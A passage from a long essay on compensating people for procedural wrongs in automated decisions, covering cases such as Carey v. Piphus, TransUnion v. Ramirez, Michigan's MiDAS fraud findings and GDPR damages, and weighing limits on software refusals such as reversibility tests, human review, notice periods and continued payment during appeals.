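In January 1974 the principal of a Chicago high school saw a pupil, Jarius Piphus, sharing what looked and smelled like a marijuana cigarette. The school suspended him for 20 days. Piphus denied it, but the school held no hearing, and officials later met his mother only to explain their reasons. Another Chicago school had suspended a sixth-grader, Silas Brisco, for 20 days for refusing to take out an earring, which his principal thought was a gang sign and Brisco called a symbol of black pride. Both families sued, and the lawsuits got Piphus back into class after eight days and Brisco after 17.

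In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what damages schools owed students they had suspended without hearings. The schools no longer disputed that they should have held hearings. The appeals court had thought the students deserved substantial damages even if the suspensions were justified. The Supreme Court disagreed and capped nominal damages at one dollar.

Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that damages are meant to compensate for injuries and hearings to prevent mistakes. If a hearing would have kept a boy in school, the school must pay for what the suspension cost him. If he would have been suspended anyway, paying him for the lost days would give him a windfall. The boys argued that anyone refused a hearing suffers distress, and that courts should presume this, as they presume injury from a serious libel. Powell answered that some people don't mind, and that some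 don't know the procedure was defective until a lawyer tells them. A pupil may also be upset about the suspension itself, as he would have been after a perfect hearing. But someone who proves that the lack of a hearing distressed him can recover damages for that distress.

Courts can award nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar, to a person whose right was breached but who can't prove a loss. Justice Powell called the right to a hearing "absolute", meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the person would have won.

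The Court therefore took the intrinsic view of whether the schools had wronged the boys and the instrumental view of how much they were owed. If an American agency refused a hundred people without a hearing, and ninety-five of the refusals were correct, those ninety-five people could claim one dollar each under *Carey*, or more if they could prove distress. Powell thought officials had other reasons to respect due process, including a 1976 law under which they may have to pay the winner's legal fees. But in *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992) the Court held that someone who wins only nominal damages should usually get no fees, which leaves lawyers little reason to take a one-dollar case.

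A claim for nominal damages, such as one dollar, can at least keep a lawsuit going after a correction. A public college in Georgia stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from talking about his religion on campus, then dropped its policy after he sued. The college argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that his claim for nominal damages was enough for the case to continue, because dropping the policy did not remedy the times the college had already enforced it. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, worried that judges would end up giving opinions with no practical effect.

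### An alert that nobody saw

Three months later the same Court took a much narrower view of injury. In 2011 a Nissan dealer in California had refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a report from the credit agency TransUnion marked him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others American companies may not do business with. The software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, according to *Son of Spokeo* (2021), an analysis of the case by the law firm Nixon Peabody.

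Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, which the credit reporting act allows without proof of loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which left each person with $4,921.10 in total.

| | Alert sent to a business | Alert never sent |
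|---|---|---|
| People | 1,853 | 6,332 |
| Their share of the reduced award | $9.1 million | $31.2 million |
| Could sue over the alert in federal court | Yes | No |

The Supreme Court split five to four. Under the Constitution, federal courts may hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete harm, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh held for the majority that Congress can't create such a harm merely by outlawing something. He found that sending a lender a false alert is close enough to defamation to count, but that keeping one on file is not, comparing it to an insulting letter that is never sent.

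Justice Clarence Thomas replied that courts had long heard suits over violations of private rights, whether or not harm followed. The ruling that let a North Carolina landowner sue a surveyor who had cut no bushes supports him. He also thought the harm in this case was obvious, and Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez* quotes his appeal to common sense about "receiving a letter identifying you as a potential drug trafficker or terrorist". But the evidence for that harm was weak. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* reports the majority's point that nobody except Ramirez had shown that they opened the letter.

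In the majority's view, if a company wrongly labels somebody and deletes the label before anyone else sees it, she has no injury that a federal court can consider. She may still be able to sue in state court, because the constitutional limit doesn't apply there.

### Refunded in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had obtained benefits by fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its finding "null and void" and returned everything it had taken. Teddy Broe missed the fraud accusation against him because the agency had sent it to an online account he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds too, and returned them after he reached someone there.

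Both accusations came from MiDAS, the software that Huq discusses. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) cites an estimate that the agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and an agency study in which about 93% of the automated fraud findings were incorrect. By Huq's figures, the software alone made about 34,000 false accusations.

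For many of these people, the refund was far less than what they had lost. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies, and reports that some families were still failing credit checks years later. Many people used the refund to pay the lawyers who had obtained it.

The agency argued that Bauserman and Broe already had a remedy because they could appeal under unemployment law. Four of the seven justices disagreed, holding that people can claim damages from the state for violating Michigan's constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch has provided a remedy at least as protective as a lawsuit. An appeal could decide whether the men were entitled to benefits. But their complaint was that the agency had taken their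 property without giving them a proper chance to answer, and returning the money didn't resolve that complaint.

Justice David Viviano, dissenting, accepted that courts can order officials to stop violating the constitution, but thought only the legislature could make the state pay for past violations. Justice Elizabeth Welch joined the majority but thought a remedy could be adequate without making the person whole, and she included refunds among the possible remedies. Under her test, an agency that returned the money within a week might owe nothing further.

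The ruling decided only that the men could bring their claim, so the justices assumed their allegations were true. The case never went to trial. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that all of them would receive more than they had lost, and that anyone whose false accusation had led to a "traumatic life event" would receive a substantial extra sum.

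That is generous by the standards of *Carey*, but it went to fewer than one in ten of the 34,000. Michigan gives people six months to bring such a claim, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the six months began on the day the agency first took a person's money. Legal News reports that only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, could take part. A man whose wages the agency began taking in 2014 was therefore excluded, and his deadline probably passed before he could have known that software had accused thousands of others.

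A separate $55 million settlement covers workers whom the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ordered to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. The agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) gives November 2024 as the deadline for claims.

### Distress under European data law

In the EU, people can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for "material or non-material damage" if an organisation has used their data unlawfully. Non-material damage means non-financial harm, such as distress, humiliation or a damaged reputation.

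The leading case, like Ramirez's, began with a label. Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies, and a man was offended to learn which party it had matched him with. The company had not passed the estimate on to anyone, so in an American federal court he would probably have been in the same position as the 6,332 in Ramirez's case. He claimed €1,000, and the Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice what he had to prove to be compensated. PayTechLaw's *ECJ Judgment* describes a disagreement among lawyers at the time over whether any breach was enough or whether the person had to suffer something worse than annoyance.

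In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR is not in itself damage, so claimants must prove that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it. But national courts may not require the damage to be serious, so even a small upset counts if it is real.

A bank employee in Germany used a networking site to tell a job applicant that the bank couldn't meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to the wrong person. The recipient, who had once worked with the applicant, forwarded it to him and asked whether he was looking for a job. A court in Darmstadt awarded the applicant €1,000. A higher court in Frankfurt overturned the award, ruling that he hadn't proved any specific harm and that humiliation, even if he felt it, wasn't damage.

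In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that feelings such as fear and annoyance can be damage if the person proves that the breach caused them. It left the German courts to decide whether this applicant had proved this. It also held that compensation may not be used to punish. A court can't raise the award because the organisation acted deliberately, or lower it because the mistake was innocent. An order not to repeat the breach can't replace any of the money either, because it prevents future injury but doesn't compensate for injury already suffered.

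That reasoning should extend to unlawful automated decisions, but the need to prove causation makes it harder to apply. If software unlawfully blocks a driver for fraud until somebody clears him on Monday, he can claim the weekend's lost earnings. If he also claims for three days of shame, the company can answer that an employee would have acted lawfully in blocking him, and he would have felt just as ashamed. Powell made the same point about the suspended boys. The driver's best reply is that an employee would have looked at the evidence and not accused him, but that makes his claim depend on the decision having been wrong.

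Few awards are large. In 2024 Germany's federal court suggested that about €100 might be right for people who had only lost control of data that strangers copied from Facebook. Mondaq reports an award of €400 to a man whose data the European Commission had sent to the United States without a valid legal basis, a judgment then under appeal. Arthur Cox's *All the Small Things* cites €7,500 in Ireland for proven distress at the serious end of the scale. The largest of these awards is the €50,000 that the Commission had to pay a scientist after the EU's anti-fraud office published personal information about her in a press release. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes the case. All these cases are about leaked or misused data, so they are only a rough guide to what a court would award for a wrong refusal.

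### When the judgment itself is the remedy

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, may award "just satisfaction" where necessary. It often awards no money because it considers its finding of a violation sufficient satisfaction.

In an early case, *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and awarded nothing beyond that finding. A prison officer had accused Sidney Golder of taking part in a disturbance, and the prison dropped the accusation. Golder wanted to sue the officer for libel, but the Home Secretary wouldn't let him consult a solicitor, which the Court found had violated his right of access to a court. In cases about unfair hearings, the Court also commonly says that it can't speculate about what a fair hearing would have decided, so it doesn't compensate applicants for the lost result either.

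British courts follow the Strasbourg approach when they award damages under the Human Rights Act. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court decided the cases of two prisoners, Daniel Faulkner and David Sturnham, whose Parole Board hearings had been late. Faulkner would have been released about ten months sooner if his hearing had been on time, and the Court awarded him £6,500. Sturnham's hearing was about six months late, and he received £300 for frustration and anxiety, though the board would not have released him even if the hearing had been on time.

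Phoning claimants first was worthwhile for the Hales' council only if being heard was worth £9 or £159. Sturnham's £300 is more than both figures, and the dollar awarded in *Carey* is less than both. Neither award settles whether the council should phone, because six months' uncertainty in prison is far worse than a missed phone call and the dollar was never meant to value the injury. But Sturnham's case shows that judges can put a modest figure on a procedural injury when the outcome would have been the same.

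### Records, apologies and inquiries

Piphus and Brisco had asked for more than money. The trial judge thought they were entitled to a declaration that the schools had acted unlawfully and to have the suspensions deleted from their records, but dismissed the case without ordering either. The appeals court called that a mistake. Deleting a drug suspension is probably worth more to a boy than most of the sums above, because he will one day apply for jobs.

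Clearing a record works well when the false entry is in one place. Michigan's agency could void a fraud finding quickly. But if the finding had led to a foreclosure, a right to correct inaccurate entries wouldn't remove the foreclosure from the family's credit file, because that entry would be accurate. The family would need a court or the agency to tell lenders why the foreclosure happened, and the lenders would have to be willing to take that into account.

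An apology can sometimes replace monetary compensation. The Court of Justice accepted this in 2024 in a case against a Latvian consumer agency that had published a video imitating a journalist without his consent. The Court said that an apology may be proper compensation, especially where nobody can restore the earlier situation, if national law provides for it and it makes up for the damage in full. It is doubtful that a court-ordered apology expresses any remorse, but it does retract what the organisation said or implied, in the organisation's own name, which is useful to somebody falsely accused.

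To give the Hales a good apology, the council would first have to find out that its program counted joint accounts twice and that its officer confirmed a total without checking it. If it sent a letter regretting any inconvenience, Margaret would learn only that nobody had investigated the mistake.

Public inquiries can find out who knew what on a larger scale than a lawsuit. Michigan's settlement ended the lawsuit there before any court had established this. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt did establish it, and its evidence led to the reopening of the first Robodebt settlement. An inquiry's findings also reach people who never sued. But governments hold inquiries after scandals, so a case about one couple's rent is unlikely to lead to one.

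The process for sharing out the Michigan settlement may also have given claimants a kind of hearing, about nine years after the software denied them one. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said his staff and the claims administrator had worked for more than a year to make sure "every claimant was heard", according to the Michigan Attorney General.

### Trivial claims, and a price for dignity

Compensating people for indignity invites claims over very minor harms. Suppose a European lender sends 10,000 refusals in a year and forgets to mention that software made the decisions. If each applicant were awarded €100, the lender would owe €1 million for an omission most of them wouldn't have noticed, and it would recover the cost from its other customers.

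The requirement of proof rules out most trivial claims, because someone who never noticed the omission can't show that it upset her. The Court of Justice's March 2026 ruling on abusive data requests also limits manufactured claims. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, describes the remaining problem as drawing a workable line between ordinary inconvenience and real harm. A threshold of seriousness would make that line easier to apply, but it would exclude small but genuine injuries, perhaps including the German applicant's.

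In practice, the cost of suing already works as a threshold. If proving €100 of distress takes three hours of a lawyer's time at €200 an hour, suing alone isn't worth the money. Most people who sue will have either large losses or lawyers who can bundle thousands of nearly identical claims. Neither group is representative of the people who suffered an indignity.

Damages needn't be a price in the sense that matters to Kant's followers, who object that dignity has none. Somebody who gets £300 after a wrong hasn't agreed to anything, and the payment doesn't make the treatment acceptable, just as compensating an assault victim doesn't give others permission to hit her. The difficulty is that an organisation that knows roughly what it will have to pay can budget for it. That is a good reason to keep compensation apart from orders and fines, as the Court of Justice does, and not to expect awards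 to individual claimants to change how an organisation treats everyone else. If the Hales' council phoned nobody and one in ten of the people it refused sued for not being heard, making the £30 calls would save it money only if the average award exceeded £300.

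## Reversibility as the test for what AI may decide alone

Damages are paid late and to few people, so governments and AI companies have also looked for rules that apply before the software acts. One is the reversibility test, which lets an AI system act without prior human approval as long as somebody can undo what it did. The test works well for many tasks, but whether it works for decisions about people depends on what counts as undoing them.

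### Four levels in Canada

Canada's rules for its federal civil service take reversibility into account. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first fill in a questionnaire, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. The directive's 2023 text describes the effects of level I decisions as often "reversible and brief", and those of level IV decisions as "irreversible and perpetual". The software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

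The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements to transparency, senior accountability and testing, but no change to who makes the final decision. The draft amendments, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between levels II and III.

Reversibility affects a system's level less than the names of the levels suggest. An earlier version of the questionnaire's guidance page distinguished the levels only by reversibility and duration. On the current page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, alongside the context and the data. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Its 20 impact questions are worth 2.6 points each on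 average, and a level spans about 42 points, so a department's answer about reversibility will seldom change the level.

Good precautions can lower a system's level, though. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as consultations and audit trails, takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. But while an audit trail makes a mistake easier to trace, it doesn't make the resulting harm, such as the loss of a year's rent, easier to reverse.

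Canada's immigration department, IRCC, filled in the questionnaire for two tools that sort work permit applications. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), it rated the stakes of these decisions as very high and their impacts as "Reversible", which added one point to a total of 52. It explained that refused applicants have 90 days to re-apply and can go to the Federal Court, and that it approves many people with earlier refusals.

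These are all ways to get a different decision. Suppose a graduate earns C$1,000 a week, has to stop work when an officer refuses her permit, and gets the permit ten weeks later on her second application. The department has reversed the refusal, but she has still lost C$10,000 in wages. The rating probably did no harm here, because the tools could only find people eligible and officers made every refusal. But a department could give the same answer, for the same reasons, about a tool that refuses people.

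EU law takes a different approach. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the act's high-risk list. One criterion is how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed, and outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Fundamental rights in the EU include human dignity and the right to an effective remedy. The Commission must also consider what redress existing law offers, excluding claims for damages.

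Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can't treat a benefits system as harmless just because a council will eventually pay what it owes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the act in July but left Article 7 unchanged. However, the article only governs which uses go on the act's high-risk list, not what a council's software may do to the Hales. The Commission must also weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

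### From deleted files to refused claims

AI companies use the test mostly for agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as editing code or placing orders. In *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025), OpenAI advises developers to rate the risk of each tool an agent uses, partly by whether its effects are reversible, and to involve a person before sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions such as large refunds. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to take special care with destructive actions, since pausing for a human's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action.

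Reversibility is a good test of what an agent that tidies a shared drive may decide alone. If it moves a folder to the wrong place, the owner notices, moves it back and loses a minute.

Someone could extend the advice to decisions about people. The argument would be that an AI system may act on its own when somebody can undo its action, and an organisation can undo a refusal by granting what it refused, so an AI system may refuse people on its own.

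The word "undo" can mean replacing a decision or repairing the harm it caused. In the folder example, undoing the action also undoes the harm. In the Hales' case, the council fully reversed its refusal, but the couple had already sold their car. If the rule only requires that someone can replace the decision, it permits far too much. The police can reverse an arrest by opening the cell door, but hardly anyone would conclude that software may order arrests on its own. If the rule requires that someone can repair the harm, it is much more plausible, but then refusals often cannot be undone. The conclusion that AI may refuse people on its own therefore depends on using the first meaning for refusals and the second for the rule.

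The owner of the folder can see the mistake and fix it herself, but a claimant has to find out that the decision was wrong, persuade the organisation to change it, and wait. As a result, an agency may reverse very few of the refusals it could.

A better version of the test would let software refuse people on its own only if the corrections they actually get would leave them with no serious harm. Many decisions fail this test, for different reasons.

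When harm builds up faster than corrections arrive, a decision fails the reversibility test because of what the person loses in the meantime. A wrong refusal of Housing Benefit fails because the tribunal takes 37 weeks. If the council could find and correct every wrong refusal by the next morning, including those nobody appealed, there would be almost no loss. Decisions about care hours and therapy after a hospital stay fail even if the correction takes only a few days. Rejecting a job application usually fails once somebody else has the job, however quickly the employer admits the mistake.

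When an organisation applies a prediction to something serious, the reason not to let AI decide alone is the lack of consideration, which a quick reversal doesn't remove. This applies to Ray's loan if he would lose his home without it, and to a risk score that marks a parent as a likely fraud. It doesn't apply to the £16,000 savings limit, because the limit doesn't involve a prediction.

Being able to reverse a serious decision does not justify letting AI make it alone when the person affected had something relevant to say and nobody asked. The clearest examples are accusations, dismissals, stopped payments and Uber's blocking of its drivers.

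Some automated refusals pass the reversibility test. If a shop's software declines a customer's instalment plan for a kettle, then accepts it five minutes later when she corrects her address, no person needed to approve either decision.

### The case for not waiting

The strongest objection to involving people is the delay it causes. A claimant who waits a week for an officer goes without rent money that week, just as she would if she were wrongly refused, and nobody can give her back either week. Software that makes fewer mistakes than officers also wrongs fewer people. IRCC gave delay as its reason for automating, after waiting times grew beyond its own standards during the pandemic and applicants complained.

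This case can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 12,700 people claim a benefit of £120 a week, and 10,000 of them are entitled to it. Software decides at once and wrongly refuses 3% of the entitled people. Officers take six weeks and wrongly refuse 6% of them. Neither pays anyone who isn't entitled. Each wrong refusal leaves the person without the benefit for 52 weeks, whether she wins an appeal or claims again a year later.

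If the software decides everything, 300 entitled people each go 52 weeks without money, a total of 15,600 weeks. If the officers decide everything, 10,000 people each wait six weeks (60,000 weeks), and 600 of them then go without for another 52 (31,200 weeks). That total is 91,200 weeks, almost six times as many. The officers eventually make back payments for the six weeks, but claimants still have to find money for rent while they wait.

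Someone who cares about dignity can object that the officers looked at each claim, while the software refused 3,000 people, rightly or wrongly, without anybody considering them. That injury would outweigh the extra 75,600 weeks only if it were as bad, for each of those people, as 25 weeks without the benefit. Few people would give up half a year's rent money to know that an officer had read their form, especially an officer who was twice as likely as the software to get it wrong. If the choice is between these two systems, the council should use the software.

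The choice is rarely that narrow, because the software's advantage comes mostly from paying 9,700 people immediately, and people need a fast refusal much less than a fast payment. The council can let the software pay everyone it finds entitled and send the other 3,000 claims to officers. The officers now have less than a quarter of the files, so suppose the wait falls to a week and a half and they catch half of the 300 mistakes.

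| Who decides | Entitled people refused | Weeks without money they were owed |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every claim | 600 | 91,200 |
| Software decides every claim | 300 | 15,600 |
| Software grants, and officers catch half its mistakes | 150 | 8,250 |
| Software grants, and officers catch none | 300 | 16,050 |

If the officers approve everything without looking, the arrangement does slightly worse than software alone, by 450 weeks. If they catch half the mistakes, it does better by 7,350 weeks. They would need to catch only about nine of the 300 mistakes to make up for the wait. The table leaves out the officers' salaries, which a council would have to count.

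The argument from speed also depends on what happens to people while they wait. Delay hurts a new claimant because she gets nothing until someone decides. It doesn't hurt someone who already receives a benefit, because the payments continue until someone decides to stop them. Waiting six weeks for his Robodebt bill would not have hurt Dan either. When the decision is to stop payments, raise a debt or accuse someone of fraud, speed mainly serves the organisation.

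The accuracy figures need checking too. A council won't learn from appeals that its software wrongly refuses 3% of entitled people. It could find out by having an experienced officer phone 200 randomly chosen people who were refused and decide their cases again. In the example, one refusal in ten is wrong, so the officer would find about 20 wrong refusals. An organisation that hasn't done something like this can't rely on the argument that its software is more accurate than its staff.

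### Machines may grant, only people may refuse

Norway's immigration directorate follows this rule, and so does most of Canada's immigration system. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software approves the eligibility of routine applications for several kinds of visa and permit, and an officer then checks for any other reason to keep the person out. In two programmes the software also gives final approval to some applications. One is the electronic authorisation for travellers who don't need a visa, which never had an impact assessment because IRCC built it before the government required them.

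California applies the rule to health insurance. Since January 2025, a state law, SB 1120, has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, has to make that decision and take the patient's own history and circumstances into account. Insurers may still use software to approve care.

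The rule answers the complaint that nobody considered the person, provided the reviewer has the time and information to do so. It also prevents the losses from any mistake the reviewer catches. Like Article 22, it doesn't give anyone a hearing. It takes up reviewers' time, and it can fail in several ways.

Officers may approve whatever they are given, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that many will. A California insurer that gives its physicians one minute to review each file complies with the letter of SB 1120 but changes little in practice.

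Software that can't refuse people can still leave them waiting. Applications that IRCC's tools don't approve go to officers, and IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for its minister, prepares her to say that complexity will always be a key factor in how long an application takes. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants often can't tell whether automated sorting played any part in a refusal or a wait of several months. An applicant who is still waiting has no refusal to appeal and no explanation to answer. SB 1120 deals with this better than the Canadian rule because it also bars software from delaying care, though that part of the law is hard to enforce unless insurers record how long each request waited and why.

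The rule fails when there isn't enough for everyone. An employer with one vacancy and 2,000 applicants can't let software grant interviews without also letting it refuse them. If the program advances the best 50, it has turned down 1,950 people, even if a person signs the rejection letters. Similarly, software that grants a woman 40 hours of care when she asked for 56 has refused her 16. The word "modify" in SB 1120 covers such partial approvals, and a law on home care would need a similar term.

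SB 1120 also covers fewer patients than it might seem to, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage and the health plans that many large employers fund themselves. The law would not help a Californian in Gene Lokken's position.

### A fortnight to reply

A council can let software refuse people but delay the effect until they have had a chance to reply. The Hales' council, for example, could have warned them two weeks ahead. Of the four limits, only this one addresses the complaint about not being heard, and it needs few staff because software could handle simple replies like Margaret's.

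Its value depends almost entirely on how many people reply. In the earlier example, the software would refuse 300 entitled people. If half of them reply and the council accepts four in five of the replies, 120 get their money within a fortnight and 180 don't. If only one in ten replies, as in the examples where few people appeal, only 24 get it. Replying to a specific question ought to be easier than appealing against a decision, so a reply rate of half isn't absurd, but it is a guess.

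The notice has to reach the person and, unlike the Hales' refusal letter, contain something they can answer. Two weeks' notice would not have helped Teddy Broe if it had gone, like Michigan's accusation, to an online account he no longer used. The time allowed also has to suit the question. Two weeks is enough to check an account number but far too short to find payslips from five years ago, so an agency that treats silence as agreement would be repeating Robodebt.

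Giving notice doesn't add to benefit spending when the person is making a new claim. When an agency wants to stop a payment, each fortnight of notice costs it £240 per person at the Hales' rate, and some of that money will go to people who aren't entitled to it. Banks can't use the limit for suspected theft, because warning the account holder gives a thief two weeks to empty the account. The bank should first freeze the suspicious transfer, leaving the rest of the account open, and then have a person look at it within hours.

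### Paying while the appeal runs

An agency can keep paying anyone who appeals until the appeal is over. *Goldberg v. Kelly* required something close to this for American welfare recipients. Continuing payment is the most complete way to prevent losses that build up before a correction. It does not address the lack of consideration or of an earlier hearing, though people may mind those less if they can still pay the rent.

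The expense of continuing payments during appeals depends mostly on how long appeals take. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 people's payments of £120 a week, 100 of them wrongly. All 100 appeal, and so do 400 of those it rightly stopped, who have nothing to lose by trying. If appeals take 37 weeks, continued payments bring £444,000 to people who are entitled to it and £1,776,000 to people who aren't. If appeals took eight weeks, people who aren't entitled would receive £384,000. Continued payment moves the cost of a slow tribunal from claimants, who usually bear it, to the government, which is the only party that can make the tribunal faster.

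Agencies are tempted to recover the money afterwards from everyone who loses their appeal. That turns the payments into a loan, and a claimant with a good case may be too frightened to accept £4,440 that she might have to repay. A government could instead write off the payments unless the appeal was dishonest, or cap the amount it recovers, and accept the expense.

Continued payment during an appeal protects only people who already receive a benefit or service. It can't help the Hales, who were making a new claim, or anyone refused a loan or a job. It works well for care, because the woman whose hours were cut from 56 to 32 by software would keep all 56 until her appeal was decided. Patients who can't afford a nursing home without their insurer would benefit most.

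### A person from the start

The remaining option is to let people choose a human decision-maker before the decision is made. This respects people who object to being judged by software at all, including those who accept that it is more accurate. In the American hiring experiment, job seekers valued this choice about as much as getting an explanation.

The choice is hard to make fair. In the benefit example, a claimant who chooses the officers waits six weeks and doubles her risk of a wrong refusal. On average she goes 9.1 weeks without the money instead of 1.6. Somebody with savings can manage that and Margaret can't, so the option would go mainly to people who need the benefit least. The council could shorten the human queue, but it would have to provide enough officers without knowing how many people will choose them. The council might also cheat by having the officer read the software's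 recommendation first. And people have to choose before they know the result, when most have no reason to expect a problem.

In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, told them to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. In April 2025 its replacement guidance, memorandum M-25-21, dropped that requirement.

M-25-21 classes a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not those decisions can be reversed. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to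 comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

Classifying systems by their effect is better than asking whether someone can reverse the decision, because a wrongly stopped disability payment is high-impact whether or not the appeal succeeds. But most of the protection OMB requires still comes after a refusal, and only for people who ask for it. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies. States run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so it would not have covered the Arkansas algorithm or MiDAS.

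### Which limit for which decision

| Limit | Loss before correction | Lack of consideration | Lack of a hearing | Little use for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people refuse | Prevents it when the reviewer spots the mistake | Answers it if the reviewer has time | No | Competitions for jobs |
| Notice and time to reply | Prevents it for people who reply | Partly, if someone or something weighs the reply | Answers it | Suspected theft, urgent care |
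| Payments continue during appeal | Prevents it for people who appeal | No | No | New claims, loans, jobs |
| A person from the start | Can make it worse if the queue is long | Answers it for people who choose it | Only if the person asks for their side | People who don't expect a problem |

The Hales needed time to reply, because they knew the one fact that would have settled their claim. When the decision is about care hours, it matters more than time to reply that a nurse can change the figure and that care continues at the old level until any appeal is over. Before accusing anyone of fraud, an agency should have a person examine the evidence and then ask the accused about it, unless a warning would let the accused hide the money. In that case, the agency can freeze only the suspect sum.

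These limits do little for job applicants. An employer can't give someone the job while she appeals, and two weeks' notice to 1,950 people would bring in more replies than it could read. The employer could instead have a recruiter read a random 50 of the software's rejections for each post and interview any good candidates among them. This would directly help only a few applicants, but the employer would learn what its software gets wrong while the job was still open.

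Many decisions need no limit on automation. Organisations can let software approve requests, except in the rare case where an applicant also wanted a person to hear her story. Small refusals that people can quickly get corrected, or avoid by going elsewhere, don't justify a reviewer's time, and the EDPS accepts that lower-risk uses may need only light oversight.

Decisions that apply fixed legal criteria are the other large group. Canada excludes them from its directive, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a system that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulation clearly requires it. Human judgement could not change that result, so a reviewer would only add delay. On that reasoning, a council's software may refuse a claimant by itself if her savings exceed £16,000.

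The exemption should cover only the comparison with the limit, not the steps that produce the total. The Hales' program applied the limit correctly, but the total was wrong because of how the program had combined a supplier's records with their form. The Canadian guide treats matching data from several sources for an officer as within the directive's scope, and a council could do the same. Software may apply a fixed rule alone when the claimant has supplied or confirmed the facts. When the facts come from another source and contradict what she said, the software should ask her about them before it refuses the claim.

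The guide also notes that the directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that created the agency. The agency pays Canada's child benefit, and the tax authority that ruined the Dutch parents paid childcare benefit.
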